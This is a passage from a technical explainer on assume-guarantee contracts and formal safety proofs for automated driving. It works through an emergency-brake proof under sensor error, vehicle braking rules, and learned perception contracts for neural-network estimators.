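Eliminating a variable exactly can produce a formula outside this fragment, such as "from some moment on, s always holds". The method therefore examines a finite window of time steps and gives an answer that is sound but may be stricter or looser than necessary. Narter and colleagues found no unsound answers in 16,000 randomised checks. On the non-trivial problems, 35 per cent of the strengthened formulas and 79 per cent of the weakened ones were exact. Running time rises steeply with the number of variables to eliminate. In one family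 of true-or-false problems, two variables took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes.

Their main example is an emergency brake, which takes under a second to compute. A supervisor chooses a speed command u from the measured distance d to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows the command to within half a metre per second. Conditions are urgent at 10 metres or less, call for a warning from there to 15 metres, and are clear beyond that. The method derives two useful conditions:

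- Composition adds the assumption that d is at least 20 metres whenever conditions are clear. The vehicle accepts only commands of at least 2 metres per second while in moving mode, but the supervisor may command as little as d/10, which is too slow between 15 and 20 metres.
- The quotient requires any supervisor to keep u ≤ d − 3/2. With a time step of one second, this leaves one metre of clearance and half a metre for the vehicle's speed error.

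The example models error in the speed but not in the distance, for which it has a measured value and no true one. Suppose the sensor reads 5 metres when the real gap is 3. The derived rule allows a command of 3.5 metres per second, but the vehicle may travel at 4, and at that speed it hits the obstacle within a second. Adding the true distance as a variable, with a measurement error of at most 2 metres, would tighten the rule to u ≤ d − 7/2. That is still a linear inequality, so the omission seems to be a choice made for the example, not a limit of the method.

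### Compatibility and contracts that hold vacuously

Suppose the estimator guarantees only an error of at most 3 metres, while the controller still assumes at most 2. The composition formula still produces a contract. But an error of 2.5 metres is possible in any weather, so no assumption about the weather can keep the error within 2 metres. Eliminating the estimate therefore reduces the contract's assumption to "false". No behaviour meets that assumption, so every component, even a car with no brakes, satisfies the contract.

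Two contracts are compatible if at least one behaviour can meet the assumption of their composition. Engineers have to check this separately, because a refinement check won't detect an impossible assumption. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) identifies (false, true) as the top of the refinement order, meaning that every contract refines it. So if the contract for the whole car has an impossible assumption, every design will pass the refinement check.

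The contract (true, false) is at the bottom of the order. Its assumption allows every environment and no behaviour meets its guarantee, so only a component with no behaviours satisfies it. Such a component can't exist, but a modelling mistake, such as two equations that contradict each other, can easily produce a model with no behaviours, and that model satisfies every contract.

The Complex Engineering Systems Laboratory at the University of Michigan lists diagnosing incompatibilities as one use of Pacti. Some impossible assumptions are hard to detect, though. Narter and colleagues give the example of a quantity that is never negative but falls by at least 1 at every step. If the quantity starts high enough, it can do this for any finite number of steps but not forever, so a check over a finite window will never find the contradiction.

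An assumption can also be possible to satisfy but exclude the situation the component is for. In the GR(1) braking example, every distance above 15 metres counts as clear, and the derived assumption requires clear distances to be at least 20 metres, so the measured distance must never be between 15 and 20. A car approaching a parked lorry can't skip that range, because under the example's bounds a car 20 metres away still has at least 15.5 metres left a second later. Every such approach therefore violates the assumption, and the composed contract guarantees nothing about it. The derived condition is best treated as a design fault to repair, perhaps by starting the warning zone at 20 metres, because accepting it as an assumption about the road would give a valid proof that doesn't cover driving up to a stopped vehicle.

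## An emergency brake proved safe step by step

For a car approaching a stationary lorry, the proof takes about a page. Let d be the real gap and v the car's real speed. Full braking slows the car by at least b = 8 m/s². When the car isn't braking, it may speed up by at most a = 2 m/s². Every T = 0.1 seconds, the controller decides whether to brake, and it can't intervene in between. The safety property is that d stays above zero.

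A car at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. The invariant is that the gap is never shorter than that:

d ≥ v²/(2b)

This allows one borderline case, where the car stops with its bumper just touching the lorry. Writing > instead of ≥, here and in the braking rule, excludes that case and leaves the argument unchanged.

### The braking rule with exact state

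If the controller doesn't brake now, its next chance comes T seconds later. In the worst case the car accelerates as hard as it can until then. It covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT, and it must still have room to stop from that speed. Not braking is therefore safe if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The right-hand side, which we call D(v), is 2 + 0.01 + 25.50 = 27.51 metres at 20 metres per second. The controller brakes fully whenever the gap is shorter than D(v) and otherwise leaves the car to the driver.

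### How two small errors cause a crash

Now suppose the estimated gap can be wrong by up to 1.5 metres and the estimated speed by up to 0.5 metres per second, and the controller applies the same rule to the estimates. It receives estimates of 27.6 metres for the gap and 20 metres per second for the speed. The gap is just over the 27.51-metre threshold, so the controller doesn't brake.

```
                                 estimate    true state
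gap                              27.6 m      26.1 m
speed                            20.0 m/s    20.5 m/s

0.1 s later, accelerating at 2 m/s²
gap                                          24.04 m
speed                                        20.7 m/s
distance needed to stop                      26.78 m
```

The controller brakes at its next decision, but by then the car needs 2.74 metres more to stop than the gap allows. It hits the lorry at √(20.7² − 2 × 8 × 24.04), or about 6.6 metres per second.

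Braking on the 27.6-metre reading would not have prevented the crash either. At 20.5 metres per second the car needed 26.27 metres to stop and had 26.1, so the invariant was already broken. If the car had also been accelerating before that reading, the wrong decision was the previous one, made at a real gap of 28.14 metres and a speed of 20.3 metres per second. The car could still have stopped from there, but the gap was below D(20.3), which is 28.31 metres, so a controller with exact information would have braked. With the same two errors, this controller read 29.64 metres and 19.8 metres per second, and kept accelerating.

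### Three contracts and a new threshold

To repair the rule, we write down what each part of the car promises. The estimates are d̂ and v̂.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimator | No fog | At every decision, d ≥ d̂ − 1.5 and v ≤ v̂ + 0.5 |
| Controller | Nothing | A decision at least every 0.1 s, and full braking unless d̂ − 1.5 ≥ D(v̂ + 0.5) |
| Brakes and car | Dry road | On a braking command, slowing by at least 8 m/s² until the car stands still; otherwise, acceleration of at most 2 m/s²; no rolling backwards |

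The estimator's guarantee limits only overestimates of the gap and underestimates of the speed. Underestimating the gap or overestimating the speed makes the car brake early, which can't bring it closer to the lorry. An estimator that limits errors in both directions refines this contract, so it can also be used here.

A reviewer can check the controller's guarantee, which involves only estimates, against the code. The brakes' guarantee involves only true quantities, which engineers can measure on a test track. Only the estimator's contract relates estimates to true quantities, so gathering evidence for it requires comparing the two.

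No component assumes anything about another, so composition is simple. The combined contract assumes that there is no fog and the road is dry, and it guarantees everything the three components guarantee. The proof has to show that these guarantees imply the invariant. The invariant must also hold at the start, so the contract needs a third assumption, that the estimator begins reporting the lorry while the car still has room to stop.

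The controller's new rule comes from the worst true state that the estimator's contract allows. For a given estimate, that is a gap of d̂ − 1.5 and a speed of v̂ + 0.5. D grows with speed, so if it is safe not to brake in that state, it is safe in every other state the contract allows for that estimate. At an estimated 20 metres per second, D(20.5) is 2.05 + 0.01 + 26.78 = 28.84 metres. Adding the 1.5 metres gives a threshold of 30.34 metres for the estimated gap. The reading of 27.6 metres is well below that threshold. The previous reading, 29.64 metres at 19.8 metres per second, was also below its threshold of 29.81 metres.

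This repair works because one action, braking, is safe in every state consistent with the estimate. No single action was safe in the example of the tyre in the road, because the car had to steer right in one state and left in the other.

### The invariant, case by case

The invariant holds at the start by assumption, and it implies that the gap is never negative because v²/(2b) is never negative. The proof must still show that the invariant holds throughout each decision period, not only at the end.

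**The controller brakes.** The gap shrinks at rate v. The stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks at v times the ratio of the deceleration to b. The deceleration is at least b, so this rate is at least v, and the gap can't fall below the stopping distance. For example, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s covers 1.96 metres in the first tenth of a second and slows to 19.2 m/s. Its stopping distance also falls by 1.96 metres, from 25 to 23.04. This case doesn't depend on the estimates, so the invariant holds even if the controller brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

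**The controller doesn't brake.** This case uses all three contracts:

1. By the controller's guarantee, d̂ − 1.5 ≥ D(v̂ + 0.5).
2. By the estimator's guarantee, d ≥ d̂ − 1.5 and v̂ + 0.5 ≥ v.
3. D grows with speed, so d ≥ D(v).
4. By the car's guarantee, after s seconds it has covered at most vs + as²/2 and its speed is at most v + as. The invariant holds at that moment if d ≥ vs + as²/2 + (v + as)²/(2b).
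5. The right-hand side grows with s, and at s = T it equals D(v). By step 3, the invariant holds throughout the period.

The controller may release the brakes during a stop if a later estimate shows enough room. A safety filter with a fixed margin could fail this way when the error jumped during braking. Releasing them is safe here as long as the contract is true, because every release has to pass the same test with the same error bound. If glare can push the error to five metres, the contract is false, and so is the conclusion that the controller is safe.

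The proof doesn't depend on the particular numbers, so it still holds if a better camera with an error of one metre lowers the threshold to 29.84 metres.

### What the margin costs

The errors may also be harmless, making the car brake earlier than it needs to. When the estimates are at the threshold, 30.34 metres and 20 metres per second, the real gap may be 31.84 metres and the real speed 19.5 metres per second. A controller with exact information would not have to brake at that speed until the gap fell to D(19.5), which is 26.22 metres. The car may therefore brake about 5.6 metres, or nearly 0.3 seconds, too early. The gap error accounts for 3 metres of this because its 1.5 metres count twice, once as the margin in the threshold and once as the actual error in the estimate. The speed error accounts for the other 2.6 metres.

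A possible speed error raises the threshold more when the car is going faster. Each extra metre per second of possible error adds about 2.6 metres to the threshold at around 20 metres per second, and about 5.1 metres at around 40.

If the road allows braking at only 7 m/s² instead of 8, the threshold rises from 30.34 to 34.17 metres. That increase of 3.83 metres is larger than the 2.83 metres added by the two estimation errors combined. For this car, a better bound on the road's grip could help more than a better camera.

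### Old estimates and missed obstacles

Suppose the estimates describe the situation 0.1 seconds ago. The worst true state then was a gap of d̂ − 1.5 metres and a speed of 20.5 metres per second. Since then the car may have accelerated to 20.7 metres per second and covered 2.06 metres. The threshold is therefore 1.5 + 2.06 + D(20.7), which is 32.94 metres. Doubling the decision period to 0.2 seconds instead would give the same threshold, because in both cases the car can travel for 0.2 seconds on the same estimates.

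A delay in the brakes raises the threshold in a similar way but needs a different proof. The braking case above assumed that the car slows down as soon as the command arrives. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks during that time but the stopping distance doesn't, so the invariant can fail even though the controller commanded braking on time. A stronger invariant would have to reserve the distance the car covers before the brakes respond.

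A controller can allow for an old estimate because it knows, or can bound, how old the estimate is, but it can't allow for a missed obstacle in the same way. When the estimator misses the lorry, the controller receives exactly what it would receive on an empty road. Any rule that brakes for the missed lorry would also brake on an empty road, so the only rule that is always safe keeps the car parked. Late detection is no better if the delay has no limit. If the lorry first appears in the estimate when the actual gap is 20 metres, a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes fully and still hits it at 8.9 metres per second.

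The guarantee suggested earlier, that every vehicle within 60 metres appears in the estimate within three camera frames, changes this if the vehicle also stays in the estimate. At ten frames a second, three frames take 0.3 seconds. A car at 20.5 metres per second covers at most 6.24 metres in that time, so the lorry appears while it is still more than 53 metres away, and the proof can start from there. The hard part is then showing that the guarantee holds for every vehicle the car will ever meet.

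### How published proofs treat the error

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved the exact-state version with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The prover uses differential dynamic logic, which can express that every run of a program, including the physical motion it controls, leads only to states with a given property. Their first model uses the same formula as D(v) and the same invariant. They verify a safety filter, which they call the safety controller. It replaces the acceleration that the everyday controller requests with full braking if the gap is too short. The proof holds for any request within fixed limits.

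Another of their models brakes later, because it uses the acceleration actually requested instead of the maximum. For a car holding a steady 20 metres per second, this lowers the threshold from 27.51 metres to 27. Simply replacing a with the requested acceleration in D fails if the car stops before the period ends. For example, a car at 2 metres per second, with a decision period of one second and a request to slow by 3 m/s², needs 0.67 metres to stop, but the formula gives only 0.56, because in it the car rolls backwards after stopping. Selvaraj and colleagues corrected the formula by treating that case separately. They also point out that the faulty formula can be proved safe if the model allows only periods of exactly full length, because the proof then doesn't cover the moments in between.

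Their models contain no estimation error. The safety controller reads the car's exact position and speed, and another module supplies the point by which the car must stop. The theorem guarantees only that the car stops by that point, so it still holds if the module places the point 1.5 metres beyond the lorry's rear bumper and the car hits the lorry.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) does include position error. Its robots drive along curves in a plane, among obstacles that may also move. At each decision, the measured position can be anywhere within a distance Δ of the real one. The controller uses the measured position, while the equations of motion use the real one. The controller can still be proved safe if the required distance is increased by Δ. For stationary obstacles and exact positions, the paper's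 required distance is algebraically the same as D(v), so a position error of 1.5 metres alone would give our car a threshold of 29.01 metres. Further models cover inexact speed measurements and brakes that deliver less than the commanded braking.

Moving obstacles add much more to the distance the car needs. If the lorry could move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, it could come 5.25 metres closer in the 2.6 seconds that our car might need to stop. For moving obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues prove a weaker property called passive safety, which means that the robot never collides while it is moving, although something may still run into it after it has stopped. They also prove that a robot following such rules can still reach its destination, so the rules don't achieve safety simply by keeping it still.

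Both of those proofs treat the controller and the motion as one model. *Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (Lunel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2019) gives each its own contract. In its example, a controller opens and closes the inlet of a water tank. The controller acts at least every 0.05 seconds, and the tank can go 0.2 seconds without a control action. The two contracts can be composed only if the first time is no longer than the second. The measurement is exact when the controller takes it but then goes out of date, so the proof needs an extra invariant relating the true level to the last measured one. With an inflow of 0 or 1 and an outflow of 0.75, the level can change by at most 0.0375 units between measurements. The method therefore handles the age of an estimate, but the example has no sensor error.

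In *Contract Automata*, Weigl, Bachmeier and colleagues (2024) verified the C code of an emergency brake assistant. A contract automaton is a finite-state machine with a contract on each transition, so what a component must guarantee depends on its current mode. The assistant has standby, warning and braking modes. It compares the time until a collision with the time the car needs to stop, and once it starts braking, it continues until the car has stopped. Four of the proof's nine checks compared the code of each block with its contract, and the other five established that the blocks fit together. None of the code checks took more than ten seconds.

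The assistant receives the distance and the speeds as inputs, and the model leaves out both the sensors that produce them and the car's motion. As in the GR(1) braking example, there is no true distance to compare with the measured one, so the model doesn't include estimation error. The contract for the whole assistant requires, for instance, that its braking status is positive exactly when it requests a deceleration, but it includes no condition on collisions. The result therefore complements the proofs above, which cover the motion but assume that the code follows the rule. Combining them would require adding the threshold from the controller's row of the table to the code's contract.

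### What vehicle rules require

Governments regulate these brakes through performance requirements and tests. In Europe and other places that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, UN Regulation No. 152 covers cars and light vans. Weigl and colleagues, writing in Germany, say that emergency braking becomes mandatory in 2024 for newly registered cars.

The American rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, issued by the road-safety regulator NHTSA. According to Aftermarket News' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the car must brake automatically at any forward speed above 6.2 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent. It must also avoid contact in a series of test scenarios at increasing speeds.

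NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and amended it that November. The amendment, Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected an error in a pedestrian test and rejected the petitioners' other requests. Litigation and a regulatory freeze then left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). The proposed two-year delay is not yet final, although NHTSA's press release is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The delay would give small manufacturers until September 2032, a year longer than large ones.

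NHTSA bases the proposal partly on preliminary tests of cars from the 2025 model year, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. At 90 mph, the top speed at which the standard requires the brakes to activate, the braking formula gives a threshold of about 110 metres for a stationary obstacle, with the same error bounds as before. An estimator would have to locate the obstacle to within 1.5 metres at almost four times the earlier distance, possibly in the dark. A looser bound would be easier to meet, but the car would then brake earlier and more often brake unnecessarily. NHTSA is also asking for data on that problem, including false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

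## Contracts for perception, built from data

The emergency-brake proof took its error bounds as given. A team with a camera and a trained network can measure the network's errors but may not know which ones matter. A fixed bound that covers the largest measured error may be too loose to be useful, even if that error is harmless where it occurs.

Astorga and colleagues therefore accept an estimate, however inaccurate, if the controller acting on it keeps the true state inside the invariant.

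### Which errors are harmless

The method starts from a proof that the controller is safe with perfect perception. That proof supplies a model of the environment and an invariant. Now take any situation that satisfies the invariant, with true values p, and give the controller an estimate p̂ instead of p. The estimate preserves the invariant if every action the controller might then choose leads to a situation that still satisfies it. The largest set of acceptable pairs is:

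Γ = all pairs (p, p̂) such that, in every situation with true values p that satisfies the invariant, acting on p̂ preserves the invariant

A pair in Γ has to be harmless in every situation because p covers only the quantities that perception estimates, and other things, such as the wetness of the road, can vary. A perception contract is a formula that accepts only pairs in Γ. It may reject some harmless pairs, because Γ itself can be too complicated to write down.

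For the toy car, which moves two metres whenever the estimated gap is above 2, Γ is easy to find. If the real gap is above 2, moving is safe, so any estimate will do. If the real gap is 2 or less, the car must stay where it is, so the estimate must be 2 or less. The contract is therefore:

gap > 2, or estimate ≤ 2

When the real gap is 3 metres, an estimate of 100 metres does no harm, but when it is 2 metres, an estimate one centimetre too long makes the car hit the wall. A fixed bound on overestimates would have to be zero for this controller, which no sensor can meet. The earlier repair was to raise the braking threshold, whereas a perception contract keeps the controller unchanged and requires accuracy only where the controller's decision depends on it.

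### Two obligations and a theorem

Two things remain to be shown, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, call conformance and correctness:

- Conformance: in every state the machine can reach, the estimator's output is one that the contract allows for the true state.
- Correctness: the closed loop stays safe with any estimator whose outputs the contract allows.

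A theorem by Astorga and colleagues gives four conditions that together guarantee the real machine is safe. The environment model must be able to reproduce every move of the real environment, and the invariant must prove the controller safe in that model with perfect perception. The contract must also be correct, and the real estimator must conform to it.

The proof is by induction on time steps. At each step, some situation in the model has the same true values as the real one and satisfies the invariant. The estimator conforms, so the contract allows its estimate, and the controller's action preserves the invariant in the model. The model can reproduce whatever the real environment does next, so the next real situation also has a match in the model.

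A solver can check correctness, because it involves no images.

### The middle of the lane and its edge

One of the two test systems is a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and the controller steers according to two estimates: the car's distance d from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error ψ, in radians. The invariant uses a single measure of how far the car is from where it should be, V = √(d² + ψ²). From one step to the next, it requires

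new V ≤ max(V, ρ)

so V may not grow, except that below a threshold ρ it may do anything that keeps it below ρ. The car starts within 1.2 metres of the centre line and 15 degrees of the right heading, which makes V at most 1.23. With ρ = 1 it can therefore never be more than 1.23 metres from the line, and the safety property allows 2 metres.

With the paper's constants, the tolerance varies widely. At 2.8 metres per second the car covers 14 centimetres in a time step of 0.05 seconds, and V can change by at most 0.15. If V is 0.85 or less, no steering command can push it above 1 in one step, so even a completely wrong estimate is harmless.

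A car 1.2 metres to the left of the line and parallel to it must not steer left. If its heading estimate is exact, the estimated position may be anywhere to the left of the line, but an estimate on the right makes the controller steer left, towards the edge. If its position estimate is exact, the heading estimate may be up to 11 degrees too far to the right before the controller steers left.

Setting ρ to zero would make the invariant stricter, but useless for real perception. If a car is two centimetres to the right of the line but seems to be two centimetres to the left, it steers the wrong way and V grows slightly. This is harmless, but it breaks the invariant. Astorga and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions and checked each training image against both versions of the invariant. All the images passed in 22 regions with ρ = 0 and in 30 with ρ = 1.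 The other ten include regions where the car is far from the line and pointing away from it. In those regions the network often fails, and the controller steers off the road.

### Learning the formula

Writing such a contract by hand would require predicting where a neural network goes wrong, which Astorga and colleagues think people can't do. Their tool, Perceptor, learns the formula from images whose true values are known:

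1. Run the network on every image and check whether each estimate preserves the invariant. The pairs that do are the positive examples.
2. A decision-tree learner produces a formula that accepts all the positive examples and rejects all the negative ones found so far. There are none in the first round.
3. A verifier, the optimisation solver Gurobi, searches for a pair that the formula accepts but that breaks the invariant in some situation.
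4. If there is one, it becomes a negative example and the process returns to step 2. Otherwise, the formula is the contract.

Ordinary decision-tree learners stop when each branch is mostly right. This one continues until it has classified every example correctly.

For the toy car, the loop might run on three positive examples: a gap of 5 metres estimated as 5.4, a gap of 3 estimated as 2.8, and a gap of 1 estimated as 1.3.

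```
round 1   formula:         accept everything
          counterexample:  gap 1, estimate 6
round 2   formula:         estimate - gap < 2.7
          counterexample:  gap 1.8, estimate 2.2
round 3   formula:         gap > 2.4, or estimate <= 1.75
          counterexample:  none
```

The second counterexample has an error of 0.4 metres, the same as the harmless pair (5, 5.4). A formula that uses only the error must accept both or reject both, so the learner has to use the gap and the estimate separately. The final formula rejects some harmless pairs, such as a gap of 2.2 estimated as 2.1, but every pair it accepts is safe.

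Perceptor can work with formulas that use only the errors in distance and heading, or with formulas that use all four numbers, the two true values and the two estimates. In both, each test in the tree compares a single quantity, or the sum or difference of two, with a constant, though the published example adds up more than two.

That example covers cars between 0.6 and 1.2 metres to the left of the centre line that already point slightly back towards it. For most estimates, its only condition is that the estimated heading is no more than 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees) to the right of the true heading. Errors to the left have no limit in this branch, since they only make the car steer harder towards the centre. A second branch accepts some larger combined errors in distance and heading if the car's position meets an extra condition.

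Rounding and approximated trigonometry can make Gurobi return false counterexamples, which a second solver, Z3, filters out. If Gurobi returns only false counterexamples, Perceptor accepts the formula, although according to the paper this is not strictly a proof of correctness. A better solver could close this small gap.

### Lanes and crop rows

For the lane-keeping car, Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images of roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The second system, CropFollow, is a small farm robot that drives between rows of corn 76 centimetres apart. Its network, equations of motion and V all differ from the car's. Its 7,733 images came from five simulated fields, which included corn at three stages of growth.

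The table gives the number of regions in which Perceptor found a contract, with ρ = 1. A region is "safe" if every training estimate in it was harmless. In the other regions, the contract had to accept the harmless estimates and reject the rest.

| System | Formula uses | Safe regions | Other regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car at 2.8 m/s | errors only | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s | all four numbers | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
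| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | errors only | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | all four numbers | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Crop robot | errors only | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
| Crop robot | all four numbers | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |

The four failures in safe regions at constant speed must be cases where the search missed a contract that exists. A contract that works for every speed from 2.5 to 3.0 also works at 2.8, and the tool found one for that range in all 30 regions. The average search time per region ranged from a few seconds to about 18 minutes, depending on the setting.

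The network has already violated the contracts in the "other" regions on the training images, so these contracts describe which errors would be harmless but can't support a claim that the system is safe there.

For new data, they ran the car 800 times for 20 seconds each and the robot 400 times for 10 seconds each. They report "precision", the percentage of pairs that the contract correctly classified as harmless or harmful. With ρ = 1, precision was about 99.9 per cent for the car in safe regions and 100 per cent for the robot. In the other regions it ranged from 80 to 99 per cent.

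These results show that the learned formulas describe harmless errors well on images they were not fitted to. The figures are not conformance rates, because a dangerous network error counts as a correct classification when the contract rejects it. A correct contract rejects every harmful pair, so its only mistakes are harmless pairs that it also rejects. A network that was dangerously wrong on every image could therefore score 100 per cent.

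The flexibility of the formulas matters most where perception is poor. An earlier method by some of the same researchers enclosed the acceptable estimates in simple shapes such as spheres. It took about 5 seconds per region, while Perceptor took more than 90. But in the regions with some harmful estimates, Perceptor's contracts covered all of the harmless training pairs, while the earlier method's shapes covered only half on average and none in the worst region.

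### From the estimate back to the truth

A controller can't check a pair against the contract without knowing the true state, but it can reverse the contract. If M(x) is the set of estimates that the contract allows at true state x, the inverse is:

M⁻¹(x̂) = all states x such that x̂ is in M(x)

If the estimator conforms, the true state is always in this set. With the toy car's contract, an estimate of 5 metres implies that the real gap is above 2 metres. An estimate of 1 metre implies nothing about the gap, but it makes the car stay where it is.

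Computing the inverse of a complicated contract is hard. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learns one directly from pairs of estimates and true values. A small neural network takes the estimate and the machine's own state and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value and also large ones, since an ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain it but be useless.

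They tested it on a small quadcopter that had to land on a pad and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 high. The main source of error was that the camera image was older than the position measurement the software combined it with. If the ellipsoid fitted inside the box, the quadcopter landed. If not, it flew to the near side of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten runs, while the same program with a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which treats every measurement as nearly exact, failed in nine.

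The learned contract depended heavily on its training conditions. The true value fell outside the ellipsoid in 0.19 per cent of measurements when the camera buffer, a software queue of images, was at its training size of 1. This rose to 2.05 per cent at size 3 and 11.05 per cent at size 5, although the network and the scene were unchanged. Each test had only about 300 measurements, so a single miss is about 0.3 per cent and the lowest figure is best read as "almost none".

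### Acting on the riskiest possible state

The braking rule allowed for every possible true state by using the shortest gap and the highest speed. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply the same idea without changing the controller. Their module, placed between the estimator and the controller, computes the possible true states for each estimate, discards those outside the invariant, and passes the riskiest remaining state to the controller as if it were the measured state.

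Their theorem requires conformance and a ranking of states by risk, in which any action that preserves the invariant in one state also preserves it in every state ranked at or below it. The true state is in the set and ranks no higher than the chosen one, so the controller's action is also safe for the true state.

Such a ranking is plausible for braking, because an action that is safe at a short gap is also safe at a longer one at the same speed. For steering, it can fail. Miao and colleagues illustrate risk by the distance from the lane's centre, which gives the same risk to a car near the left edge and one equally near the right edge, even though the steering that saves one endangers the other. If the set contains both, the theorem doesn't apply. The tyre in the road posed the same problem. In their experiments, Miao and colleagues combined several distances into one risk score and chose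 the weights by trial and error.

The experiments used a driving simulator, with one network detecting the vehicle ahead and LaneNet finding the lane. The car had to follow the vehicle at a safe distance and stay in its lane. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios:

| What the controller acted on | Safe scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| True state | 54 of 54 |
| Estimate | 9 of 54 |
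| Riskiest possible state | 42 of 54 |

The plain estimate was good enough in nine scenarios, all in clear weather. The module kept those safe and made 33 of the other 45 (73 per cent) safe too. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception, so the module didn't achieve safety by making the car drive very slowly.

In the 12 remaining failures, the true state had fallen outside the computed set, according to the logs. That set came from a Bayesian neural network, which gives a spread of answers instead of one. The network was trained on about 5,000 pairs from three hours of driving. On data held back from training, the set contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of cases. The theorem requires 100 per cent, so most of the safe runs probably depended partly on luck or on errors that happened to be harmless.

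The choice of controller also mattered. Three steering methods used the same networks and the same learned set, but nine of the 12 failures occurred with one method, three with another, and none with the third. Different controllers take the car through different states, and some may recover better from a bad estimate. A conformance rate measured with one controller may therefore not hold for another.

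### Conformance is tested, not proved

The main objection to perception contracts is that nobody can prove conformance, because the images a camera might record on a real road have no definition. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, criticise the guarantees of such methods as "probabilistic and non-compositional". "Probabilistic" is fair, because the evidence for conformance comes from samples, but "non-compositional" seems too harsh for the theorem above, which combines separate claims about the estimator and the rest of the system.

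Li and colleagues produced such evidence for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, using the perception code of a prototype system. They fitted a contract to sampled images and computed the aircraft's reachable set under it. When this set extended outside the safe approach path, they divided the starting states more finely, removed some of the lighting conditions and fitted the contract again. The result is a contract and the conditions under which it proves the landing safe.

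After 12 rounds, 92.4 per cent of about 40,000 sampled estimates were inside the contract. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, bounds the true rate from below:

true rate ≥ measured rate − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), with probability at least 1 − δ

For n = 40,000 samples and δ = 0.001, the correction is 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate is at least 91.5 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. Strictly, the inequality applies only to samples that were not used to fit the contract. These samples were used to fit it, but there are so many that the difference is probably small.

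At a rate of 92.4 per cent, about one estimate in 13 breaks the contract, so the theorem does not apply to the real estimator. All 30 test landings in the approved conditions were still safe, although one left the computed reachable set. Eight of ten landings in the removed conditions were unsafe. The method also found a hazard that few people would have listed in advance. At certain sun angles, glare hid the runway markings in normal daylight, though the same angles helped in dim light.

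All these rates rest on the assumption that images in service come from the same distribution as the samples, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. A change as small as the quadcopter's camera buffer can violate that assumption. Turning a rate per image into a probability for a whole trip requires further assumptions.

In reply to the objection, Astorga and colleagues propose monitoring conformance wherever the truth can be measured, such as on a test track with extra position sensors. Checking one pair takes about 0.003 seconds, so the monitor can run while the car drives. They argue that this test is also stricter than checking whether the car stays within its invariant. In one simulated case, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet detected only two lanes, so the car's estimated position was in the left one and it failed to steer right. The car was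 moving slowly enough to stay within the invariant, so a monitor that checked only the invariant would have reported nothing wrong. The error still violated the contract, because at higher speed it would have taken the car outside the invariant.

This advantage applies only to conditions that the image doesn't show. An estimate that passes the check on a dry road would also be safe with less grip. But rain changes the image as well as the grip, so the network may give a different estimate, and tests on dry roads provide no evidence about that estimate.

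In some restricted settings, researchers can define the set of images. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts with a three-dimensional model of a scene, made of coloured blobs fitted to photographs. It then computes limits on the colour of every pixel across a chosen range of camera positions. A follow-up with the same main title (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) carries such limits through neural networks. The result covers every view of the modelled scene within the chosen range, but it applies to the real scene only if that scene matches the model.

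Santa Cruz and colleagues go further for flat objects of known shape, such as road signs and runway markings. The laws of perspective determine what a camera sees from each position, so they can generate the exact black-and-white image and train an estimator on it. They then test the estimator on a grid of camera positions and angles, and bound its error everywhere in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

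Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. The term δ bounds how far apart two camera positions can be and still produce the same image, which can happen because pixels are coarse. L₁ bounds how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L₂ bounds how fast the estimate changes with the image. The error can therefore grow only by a known amount between grid points.

One neural network that reads images of a sign has a proved error bound, which a controller's contract could use directly. The bound requires the whole sign to be visible, the real image to differ from the generated one by no more than a set number of pixels, and other objects in view to intrude only slightly. A car could use such an estimator to find its distance from a stop sign, but not from a lorry, because lorries come in too many shapes.

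## Deriving how much error a controller can tolerate

The worked proof of the emergency brake derived a braking threshold from two error bounds, 1.5 metres for the gap and 0.5 metres per second for the speed. Engineers often face the reverse problem, where the controller and the car already exist and someone has to tell the camera supplier how accurate the estimator must be.

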